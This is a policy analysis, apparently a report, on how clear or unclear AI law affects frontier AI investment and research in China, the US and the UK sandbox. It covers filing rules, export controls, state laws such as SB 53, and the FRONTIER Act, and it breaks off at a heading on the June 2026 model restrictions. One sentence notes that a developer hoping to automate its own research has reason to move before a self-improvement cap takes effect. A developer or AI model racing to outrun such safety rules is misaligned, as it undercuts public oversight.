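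One possible remedy for unclear regulation is a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies try out new financial products under a regulator's supervision. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, found that companies raised 15% more capital after entering Britain's sandbox. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%, and they were more likely to survive and to patent.

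The difficulty is that companies entering a sandbox may have been more promising from the start, since they chose to apply and the regulator chose to admit them. A company might also apply just as it prepares to raise money, which would make the sandbox look effective even if it did nothing. Cornelli and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing companies that entered early with those that entered later, since the regulator had judged both good enough to admit. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, the working paper, reports similar results from this comparison, but the comparison cannot fully rule out that companies timed their applications around fundraising.

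Even if the sandbox caused the whole increase, clearer regulation may not have been the reason. The working paper gives two explanations: investors learned more about the companies, and regulatory costs or uncertainty fell. The first may have little to do with regulation, since investors may treat admission to the sandbox as a sign of quality. The second combines the effect of less burdensome rules with the effect of clearer ones.

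Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found evidence that the British sandbox had benefits beyond the companies that took part. If so, comparing participants with other companies would understate the programme's effect on the industry as a whole.

### What could carry over to frontier AI

Frontier AI research is done by a few rich companies, so a single company's decision can outweigh the average response of all the others. The German power industry is the closest match, because a few large companies there made expensive, long-lived investments while the rules were unsettled. At least two of their motives have clear counterparts in AI. An AI developer may reserve chips and electricity early so that its rivals cannot, and one that already owns data centres can get more out of a new model. The effect of institutional pressure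 is harder to predict, since some governments and customers want AI companies to move faster and others want them to slow down. The risks also differ, because carbon rules made some power stations more expensive to run, whereas a government may forbid the release of an AI model.

Stern's finding on guidelines could apply wherever officials review a model before release, though it would mainly concern the release date. Delay could be more damaging in AI than in medicine. The first medical device of its kind had the market to itself for 3.8 years on average, so a 7.2-month delay was less than a fifth of its lead. An AI developer's lead may last only a few months, and a 7.2-month delay could use up all of it.

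Guidelines may also arrive too late to help. The first company to seek approval for a drug-eluting stent applied in 2002, six years before the FDA published its criteria. AI developers would replace their models many times in six years, and criteria written for one generation might not suit the next. Guidelines on procedure, such as which documents to submit and how long officials have to reply, would probably stay useful longer than guidelines on technical tests.

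The findings about small companies probably do not extend to the leading developers. Lighter FDA rules attracted new companies because approval was a large part of the cost of a device. The main expense of a frontier model is computing power, so a start-up that saved its entire legal budget still could not afford to train one. An extra 15% in capital would also change little for a developer with cash reserves like Anthropic's. The GDPR and sandbox studies are more relevant to start-ups that build products on other companies' models, particularly start-ups that depend on foreign investors.

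Another problem with the carbon experiment is that stricter climate policy makes green projects more profitable, while stricter AI law usually makes new models less profitable. The trade-off of €1.40 per percentage point therefore has no equivalent for model development. The experiment is more comparable to investment in products that AI law would require, such as safety tests and monitoring tools, because companies have more reason to invest in those if they believe the law will last.

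The same distinction weakens the argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) that clear rules would help AI and that uncertain liability paralyses it. Abiri's example from the car industry is that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". Those companies make electric cars, which the standards encourage. Similar rules for AI might create a market in safety testing without leading anyone to train a more capable model.

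The GDPR studies' method may be more useful for AI than their numbers. Like the GDPR, the EU's AI Act has separate dates for adoption and enforcement, so researchers could compare funding after each. That would work for start-ups, which are numerous enough to provide a comparison group, but not for the few companies at the frontier.

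## Do China's detailed rules help or hinder its leading AI developers?

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, two years before the EU's duties on general-purpose models. The Chinese rules set out in some detail how to offer a chatbot to the public in China. The law is less clear about selling an AI company to foreigners or releasing a model abroad, because officials have much more discretion over both. The government acted in both areas in 2026.

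### From finished model to public chatbot

The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies. Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing, according to the Library of Congress (2023). That phrase could cover almost any popular chatbot. *China's AI Landscape* (Qian) describes filing as a condition of launch for every model open to the public.

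A company has to finish its model before it applies. It tells the regulator how it trained the algorithm and on which datasets, and submits its own assessment of the algorithm's security. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the procedure to a registry that the government built for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed, and later reused for chatbots. The public can read a shortened version of each filing.

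The company also has to test what the model writes. TC260, a standards committee associated with the CAC, published the details in 2024. A company should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and put 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers should be acceptable. The model should also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse nearly everything.

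The percentages are clear, but somebody still has to decide which answers are acceptable. China's 2022 rules on synthetic content require it to "adhere to the correct political direction", which gives developers little guidance. A later national standard has more on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the standard as *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*. In its introduction, CSET doubts that the stricter parts are enforceable, because competition is fierce and developers replace their models quickly.

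Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content with a visible notice and a hidden tag in the file. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026 and that the labelling rules were one of the main causes. Labels are easy to add and check, so penalties for omitting them reflect a failure to comply more than unclear law.

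### How long approval takes

By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Singer and Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, account for the rest, with 64 in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Local regulators had by then registered another 435 applications and functions, many of which run on a model that another company has already filed.

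A broader count includes simpler tools, such as face-swapping apps and product-picture generators. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* found 3,739 of these registrations up to April 2025. Alibaba, the e-commerce company, had 66, while DeepSeek, whose R1 model had surprised American developers that January, had three. The number of registrations a company has therefore doesn't indicate whether it does frontier research.

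Qian estimates that review usually takes two to five months for a new model and two to three months for a product built on an existing one, with large differences between cases. The range matters as well as the average, because a developer that plans for two months and waits five falls three months behind schedule.

Developers seldom go through this review more than once, however. The registry lists families of models rather than individual versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as a single entry. The government intended one of its filing systems to track updates, but Qian found that only a few developers had refiled. If officials insisted on a new review for each version, the system would be much more burdensome for a company that releases several a year, and would slow its work at the frontier.

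The published figures are also imperfect evidence that the system works well. They include only successful filings, so they do not give an approval rate, and local governments pay companies to file. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its maximum reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and dozens of cities offer between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing. By comparison, MiniMax, a leading start-up, reported spending about $535,000 to rent the computing power used to train its M1 model. For a small developer, the reward could exceed the cost of filing. If so, the growing totals would reflect subsidies as much as clear procedure.

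### What the 2023 draft would have required

The CAC's first draft, published in April 2023, was much stricter. It covered research as well as public services and required both training data and output to be "true and accurate". Sheehan called the accuracy requirement a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots, which produce false statements unpredictably. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposals for softer wording, and Singer and Sheehan report that the search company Baidu and other large firms quietly lobbied for similar changes.

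The final text appeared in July, after what The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* calls an unusually quick three months. Pi (2024), in *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example*, found that it had turned several duties about training data into something closer to guidelines. The main changes were:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final Measures, July 2023 |
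|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Providers must ensure that data and output are true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Security assessment | All providers, before serving the public | Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Research | Within the scope of the rules | Exempt unless the organisation offers a service to the public in China |

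The new text kept much of the original purpose, and providers still have to remove illegal content, correct the model that produced it and report the matter to the authorities. But it also promised state support for the technology, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, signed it directly after the CAC. According to Teng (2023), Jeremy Daum, who translates and comments on Chinese law, wrote that many of the strictest controls now gave way to promoting the industry.

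The exemption is the most important change for research. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Measures do not apply to organisations that research, develop and apply generative AI without serving the public within China. A company may therefore train the largest model it can afford, test it and use it internally without filing anything. In this respect China's rules are lighter than California's SB 53, which covers a developer as soon as it begins a large enough training run.

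Filing can still affect research indirectly, because a developer that intends to release its model has to choose training data with the later review in mind. This is unlikely to stop a well-funded laboratory from experimenting.

Baidu built its chatbot, Ernie Bot, before China had published even a draft of the rules, so only the public launch had to wait. The company opened the chatbot to invited users in March 2023, a month before the draft appeared, and by September it had government approval to offer it to everyone. The delay may have had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or doubts about the chatbot's quality.

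The final text still uses "provider" for both companies that train models and those that build applications on them. Pi points out that, read literally, the rules require a company using somebody else's model to prevent discrimination in the choice of training data, although it cannot see the data or the model's design. Local registration for applications that use a filed model has since given such companies a procedure to follow, but it does not settle who is responsible when the underlying model causes harm. This ambiguity mainly affects smaller firms, since the leading developers train their own models.

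### Growth and control by turns

A developer that knows the filing procedure still has to guess whether it will last. Singer and Sheehan divide the period since 2017 into four eras and argue that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles. In their account, leaders loosen control to encourage growth when they think the country is behind in technology or the economy is weak, and tighten it again when they feel strong.

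From 2017 to early 2020, China pursued a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, with heavy investment and little regulation. Its share of global equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. Between 2020 and late 2022, when Chinese firms dominated facial recognition and many officials believed the country had largely caught up, the government cracked down on technology companies. The third era began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chinese chatbots were plainly behind and economic growth was poor, and the government softened the 2023 draft and put off a planned national AI law. The fourth era began with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. Technological confidence had returned, which favoured tighter control, but the economy remained weak, which favoured looser rules. Singer and Sheehan therefore expected Beijing's next moves to be harder to predict.

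If this account is right, a Chinese developer's own success makes stricter rules more likely. The developer might therefore hurry to earn as much as possible while policy is permissive, but avoid commitments that pay off only after many years.

The history is too short to show that Chinese policy moves in a cycle. It contains only one full cycle, from growth to control and back, and each shift coincided with other large events, including the pandemic and American restrictions on chip exports. Singer and Sheehan also fitted the pattern to events that had already happened. Their expectation that control would tighten after DeepSeek is a better test, and the government's actions in 2026 mostly match it.

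### The crackdown and investment

The 2020–2022 crackdown shows how quickly and severely officials can act against large companies. In November 2020 they halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, days before it was due to raise about $34 billion. They later fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi just after its shares started trading in the United States. New restrictions also destroyed much of the for-profit tutoring industry, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars.

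Bloomberg reported in January 2022, using figures from the data company Preqin, that venture capital investment in China had risen by about half in 2021, to a record $131 billion. Money moved away from consumer internet companies and towards fields that the government favoured, such as semiconductors. Investors initially seem to have followed the government's preferences rather than pulled back for fear of arbitrary action, which might have reduced investment in every field. However, a worldwide boom in venture capital that year also pushed up the total.

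The crackdown is a poor measure of the effects of unclear AI law. It mostly targeted finance, e-commerce and transport, and its measures were both severe and unexpected, so either their severity or their unexpectedness could have caused a fall in investment in those industries. The delayed effects are even harder to isolate. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost 50% in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, in the same months that R1 made DeepSeek famous. Singer and Sheehan attribute the drop to a combination of slow growth, regulatory scrutiny and geopolitical uncertainty, but don't say how much each contributed.

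### Lenient enforcement

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese regulation, thinks China's AI rules are much less strict than they look. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang argues that they give the public little protection and serve mainly to signal to companies and local officials that Beijing wants the industry to grow. On this view, China's approach may give its developers a short-term advantage over American and European competitors but also raise the risk of accidents. Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024) describes how such leniency can end, with regulators who left an industry alone for years competing to punish it once the top leadership signals displeasure.

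Enforcement is also selective. The CAC's compliance audits concentrate on how models answer politically sensitive questions. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of conversations at a Shanghai AI conference in July, also reports that regulators were much more interested in content than in catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. Officials also enforce the labelling rules, which are specific enough to check. But Singer and Sheehan considered many provisions in the rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic content too vague to enforce, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy".

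Lenient enforcement makes a strict rule less burdensome, but it does not make the rule clearer. A developer that ignores a vague provision because everybody else does cannot be sure that officials will keep tolerating this, and they could use the provision against a company that had lost political favour. Even with lenient enforcement, the leading laboratories told Graylin that they follow government rules and already find them burdensome. They generally treated safety as a legal requirement rather than a research aim of their own.

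New legislation has so far done little to reduce this discretion. The CAC has not rushed to issue more binding rules on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. It works instead through TC260, which revises a national safety framework every year. Annual revision lets officials keep up with the technology and gives companies a hint of what may later become compulsory, but a developer planning a data centre for the next decade has guidance for only about the first year. An October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that promises both support for research and stronger risk monitoring, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

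### The Manus order

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research or booking for users. Its Chinese founders started the company in 2022. In April 2025, Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment that valued Manus at $500 million, and in July the founders moved the company to Singapore. Meta agreed in December to buy it for more than $2 billion, and according to Caixin Global (2026), the purchase was complete before the year ended.

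The NDRC opened a security review in January. On 27 April 2026 it prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to withdraw, in a one-line statement. Chan, Leung and Chan (2026), in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, called the move unexpected. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) reported that the agency gave no reason except that it was acting in accordance with laws and regulations.

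The review procedure was clear, but it was hard to know whether a company in Singapore still counted as Chinese. Since 2021, foreign buyers have had to notify the authorities before taking control of a Chinese business in "key technologies" or other sensitive fields, according to *The Meta-Manus deal*, a Beijing lawyer's analysis (Zhou, 2026). Review has three stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, with extensions in special cases. Zhou concludes that officials looked at where the technology, staff and data came from and disregarded the address of the head office. The ban on Meta's acquisition of Manus was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in Chinese AI under the 2021 rules, so the two companies had no earlier case to go by.

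The order concerns ownership and did not stop any research or model release. It matters for research because investors fund start-ups hoping to sell their shares later. If the government can cancel a sale after completion, a start-up with Chinese founders is worth less to an American fund. On the day of the decision, Bloomberg Law predicted that the ruling would have a chilling effect on the industry, and *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reported such an effect among founders. Neither gave figures for lost investment.

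The loss may have been smaller than it looked. Graylin heard in July that Tencent, the Chinese owner of the messaging service WeChat, was buying Manus for more than Meta had offered. If that report is correct, the investors lost their choice of buyer but still made their profit. Future founders also now understand the rule better, though they have learned that it is strict. Zhou advises investors not to assume that they will still be able to sell to a foreign technology company. A lower chance of such a sale would reduce the expected return from a Chinese start-up even if everybody understood the law.

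### Models for foreign users

In July 2026 Chinese developers faced a different uncertainty, over whether the government would limit foreign access to their most advanced models. Officials led by the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss such limits, which could cover even open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. According to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026), a summary of Reuters reporting, the limits might apply only to future models or might never come into force. The officials were also considering limits on who could fund domestic AI start-ups.

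Later that month, the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that nobody in government was pressing them to stop publishing their models. Graylin offers three explanations: the laboratories did not yet know about the planned restriction, the government was divided, or the restriction was narrower than the reports suggested. The laboratory heads apparently could not tell which was true, or would not say.

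On 16 October, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data. Most other AI technology could still be exported. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, and one of the ministries promised simplified licences for open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, but companies had to register certain transfers abroad from the day of the announcement.

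DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within a week. MiniMax's registration covered some models it had not yet released. *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, quotes the founder of a start-up that sells to businesses abroad. The founder said that before the October draft, small companies had to judge for themselves what was lawful, so many pursued foreign business cautiously. The two registrations gave them an example to follow.

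This is the most direct testimony from China that unclear law held companies back, and it came just as the government was proposing stricter controls. The founder preferred a rule with a known procedure to having no rule and not knowing the limits. But the testimony comes from one anonymous person who was speaking about sales, not research, and the news report that quoted the founder relied partly on an account linked to state television for its main story. A small exporter can also infer little from two approvals for famous companies about how officials would treat an unfamiliar one.

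The leading laboratories have good reason to care about these rules. Graylin found that text chatbots earn little in China, so a growing share of the laboratories' income comes from abroad. That business does not require filing with the CAC. As foreign sales grow, these rules, which are the newest and least settled part of Chinese law, become more important to the developers than the filing requirements they know best.

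### Did filing help the leading developers?

Some evidence suggests that having a known procedure helped developers. National filings rose sevenfold between 2023 and 2025. Z.ai and MiniMax filed nearly a year before most other start-ups, and both have since gone public in Hong Kong, so complying early did not prevent them from raising money. Private companies, which have the most to lose from arbitrary decisions, developed most of the registered models. Singer and Sheehan thought TC260's standards generally gave developers a clearer path to compliance but remained highly burdensome.

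This evidence doesn't show what would have happened under vaguer rules. The final Measures were clearer and lighter than the draft, and they came when technology companies were eager to have a chatbot. Comparing 2022 with 2024 would therefore mix the effect of clearer rules with the effects of lighter rules and of ChatGPT. Z.ai and MiniMax may also have filed early because they were already ahead of the others.

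The rules may also have helped Chinese developers by shielding them from foreign competition, a benefit that did not depend on a clear filing procedure. Pi noted that no foreign company was offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public, although the Measures did not expressly forbid it. Chinese developers had a very large market without competition from OpenAI or Google.

For the leading developers, I-need-not-file research and rarely enforced refiling probably matter more than the precision of the tests.

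A laboratory can experiment freely, wait a few months for its first approval and then improve the model for years under the same entry. This fits Zhang's view that loose enforcement was an advantage, and explains how developers could call the rules burdensome and still move quickly. Funding and US chip export controls also limited what they could train, so neither their progress nor their remaining gap with Anthropic and OpenAI reflects Chinese regulation alone.

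Since DeepSeek's success, officials have controlled the company in ways that the filing rules don't cover. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that provincial officials screen investors before they can meet the company's leaders and have told recruiters to stop approaching its staff, and that some staff have handed in their passports. Graylin describes the company as now partly state-owned, with a valuation based partly on expected state support. Investors can look up the tests that an ordinary Chinese chatbot company has to pass, but to assess DeepSeek they would need to know what officials want from it and for how long.

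## How clear is the law for AI developers in the United States?

An American developer can usually train and release a model without asking any official first, because Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. American law is therefore light, but it is hard to predict. Its rules come from several sources, and different people can change each one:

- **Executive orders** instruct federal agencies. The next president can revoke them in a day.
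- **State statutes** impose the most specific duties on developers. Congress could override them.
- **Consumer protection law** forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Legislators wrote most of it long before chatbots existed, so officials and judges have to decide how it applies to them.
- **Procurement decisions** determine whose models federal agencies buy, and on what terms.
- **Lawsuits** can make a developer pay for harm after release, under principles that courts work out case by case.

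### Federal reversals

President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order on AI less than 15 months after Biden issued it. Any company that had built a system to report its training runs under the order no longer needed that system, and the revocation showed developers that a federal AI rule could be short-lived.

The debate then turned to whether states could make their own rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A compromise shortening the proposed moratorium from ten years to five had failed to save it. By November, Republicans were looking for another way to block state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

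Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to contest state AI laws. States whose AI rules the administration considers "onerous" also lose access to some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports the view of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state AI laws.

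A developer reading these documents finds two opposing legal opinions and no ruling that settles the question. The state laws stay in force in the meantime, so a cautious company has to spend money complying with rules that may not last.

Colorado replaced its AI Act of 2024 before any court had settled the legal challenges to it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the act, and in May 2026 the governor signed a weaker law based mainly on notices. A company that had waited to prepare for the original act avoided paying for some work that the new law made unnecessary, which illustrates the value of the option to wait. However, Colorado's law mostly concerned automated decisions in areas such as hiring and had little to do with training frontier models.

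Other states were still expanding their AI laws in June 2026, six months after Trump's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and became the pattern for later laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls SB 53's transparency provisions substantially identical to those in New York's RAISE Act and in SB 315, which Illinois passed in 2026. All three laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with large revenues.

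A large developer has to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it also has to publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and risks. If a critical safety incident occurs, such as the theft of a model's trained parameters, it has to tell the state. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison shows where the laws differ:

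| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline for reporting a critical incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Largest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| **Regular filings on who owns the company** | No | Yes | Yes |

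Some of these duties begin well before release. The safety framework has to cover the security of the model's parameters and the company's decisions about using a model internally, so it affects models the public may never see. The report on a new model is due only at release. Developers have to write down and disclose what they do, but they don't need a state's permission to start training.

SB 53 is clear about which developers it covers but vague about how good their safety frameworks must be. Bullock notes that xAI complied by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory terms, while its competitors typically disclosed much more. The vagueness helps developers because they can choose the less demanding interpretation.

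Vague wording is riskier for a developer when someone else has to apply it. Illinois requires independent audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Bullock doubts that such wording is enough to make audits work, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write more detailed rules.

California began to fill this gap in September 2026. Ramos, in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, describes one law that sets up a framework for auditing AI systems and another that creates a state registry of auditors. But a state can also delay its laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill postponing the California AI Transparency Act in the same season that he signed SB 53, as the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) reported.

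### Contracts, investigations and lawsuits

Even a developer that complies with every state law can't be sure how officials will use their broader powers. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

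The courts have disagreed about such designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

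The uncertainty in this case is about how officials will use their discretion. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Any company that hosts and updates its models has that ability, so another developer could not tell from its technology alone whether the Pentagon might treat it the same way. It could reasonably guess from the history of the dispute, though, that accepting the military's terms would help it avoid a similar designation. The designation threatens sales, which help fund later training runs, but it does not forbid any research.

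The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Design changes would affect research as well as sales, but so far Anthropic has only said that they might happen.

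In this investigation, it is unclear both what an existing rule means and how officials will use it. A company's broken safety promise might count as deception, or only as a mistake. A detailed safety framework gives investigators more statements to compare with the company's conduct. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. If developers take that advice, a vague federal standard could lead them to disclose as little as state law allows.

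State attorneys general have used lawsuits instead. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users.

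A judgment or settlement in these suits would clarify at least part of what older law requires of a new product. The allegations concern a product already on sale, so the suits would most directly affect how OpenAI designs and markets ChatGPT. A large damages award could still make investors warier of consumer chatbots in general.

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November, with 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats by WilmerHale's count. They take over in January, but Trump remains president and can veto their bills.

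The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan put forward in July after publishing a broader draft in June. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duty in the July version:

- Every developer that has begun training a model above 10^26 operations would report critical incidents, and would publish a report on the model when releasing it.
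- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have a licensed outside body assess its risks continuously.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order, based on a preliminary finding, would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

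The bill would be much stricter than SB 53 for the leading developers. It would also give them a known procedure, which they lacked when the government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. Federal officials could use no other power to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but they might still restrict one on other grounds.

Other parts of the bill are less clear. The outside body would judge whether a developer had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two careful assessors could easily disagree. A new official would also have 180 days to write three sets of detailed rules. Passing the bill would therefore create new doubt about what it meant.

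The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would instead set a federal minimum. States could keep laws that protect the public more than the federal one, which would override only weaker laws. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which laws are more protective. A state law with a shorter reporting deadline but lower fines than the federal law could be judged either stronger or weaker.

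California may soon make that question more important. Governor Newsom vetoed a bill requiring a "kill switch" for dangerous models in 2024, but revived the idea in September 2026 when he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would require independent testing during training and before release, and let the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

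These proposals would affect research much more directly than SB 53 does. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably have blocked the testing requirement. The shutdown power and the cap might have survived, because neither is obviously a rule about transparency, audits or incident reports. Under the November version, California could probably keep all of them.

A complete federal override of state AI laws looks unlikely soon. Before the election, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that many Democrats considered the FRONTIER Act a nonstarter because of its effect on state law. It also quoted the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who thinks no national compromise is possible without overriding state laws on frontier models. Each side can block the other, since Democrats will need some Republican votes to pass a law.

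Congress has also been slow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, thought after the election that the chances of a federal law within a few months were poor but far from zero, and that the states were most likely to act quickly. A developer planning its work for 2027 should therefore expect stricter rules from California without knowing what they will require. A developer that hopes to automate its own research has a reason to do so quickly, before any cap takes effect.

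### Do differing state laws discourage investment?

Supporters of a federal override say that a patchwork of state laws makes AI development more expensive and uncertain. Obernolte promised that the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Some developers support both state law and a national standard. Anthropic backed California's SB 53, but its co-founder Jack Clark said that federal standards were still important to prevent a patchwork (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI did not endorse SB 53.

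The usual reply is that a large developer can satisfy several similar laws with one set of practices. Brookings argues that companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states, so SB 53 in effect sets a national standard. For example, a developer that reports every critical incident within 72 hours, and within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger, meets the deadlines in California, New York and Illinois. Its lawyers would still have to check small differences in how each state defines an incident.

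Existing state laws mostly require developers to write documents and report events, which costs little compared with a frontier training run. The fines are also small. The largest fine for a single violation of SB 53 equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. These laws are therefore unlikely to have stopped a leading laboratory from training a model.

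This reply depends on the laws staying similar. If California required one set of tests during training and New York required another, a developer might have to run both. If California capped research on self-improvement, a company with laboratories there would have to obey the cap or move the work. Requirements like these could plausibly change where companies invest.

But much of that cost would come from how strict the rules are. A federal law that copied California's proposals would give the whole country one standard, but developers would still have to pay for the tests and obey the cap. A company that objected only to differences between states should welcome such a law.

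Comparing investment between states would not establish whether state AI laws deter developers. These laws apply to companies based elsewhere, so a developer could not escape New York's rules by having its head office in California or Texas. Any deterrent effect would therefore be spread across the country, and a state with strict laws might lose no more investment than its neighbours.

Share prices offer a national measure, but they are hard to interpret. Technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). Investors may have expected stricter laws, longer uncertainty or more obstacles to building data centres, and the fall in prices can't show how much each fear contributed. Later that month Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, while the FTC was still investigating it and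 the Pentagon's designation remained in force.

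## What happened when the US government suddenly restricted AI models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own. Neither company could have predicted from any published rule when this would happen. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether unclear law deters frontier AI work. Some of the results are public because Anthropic had to disclose its finances when it sold shares that autumn.

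### From a voluntary order to a worldwide shutdown

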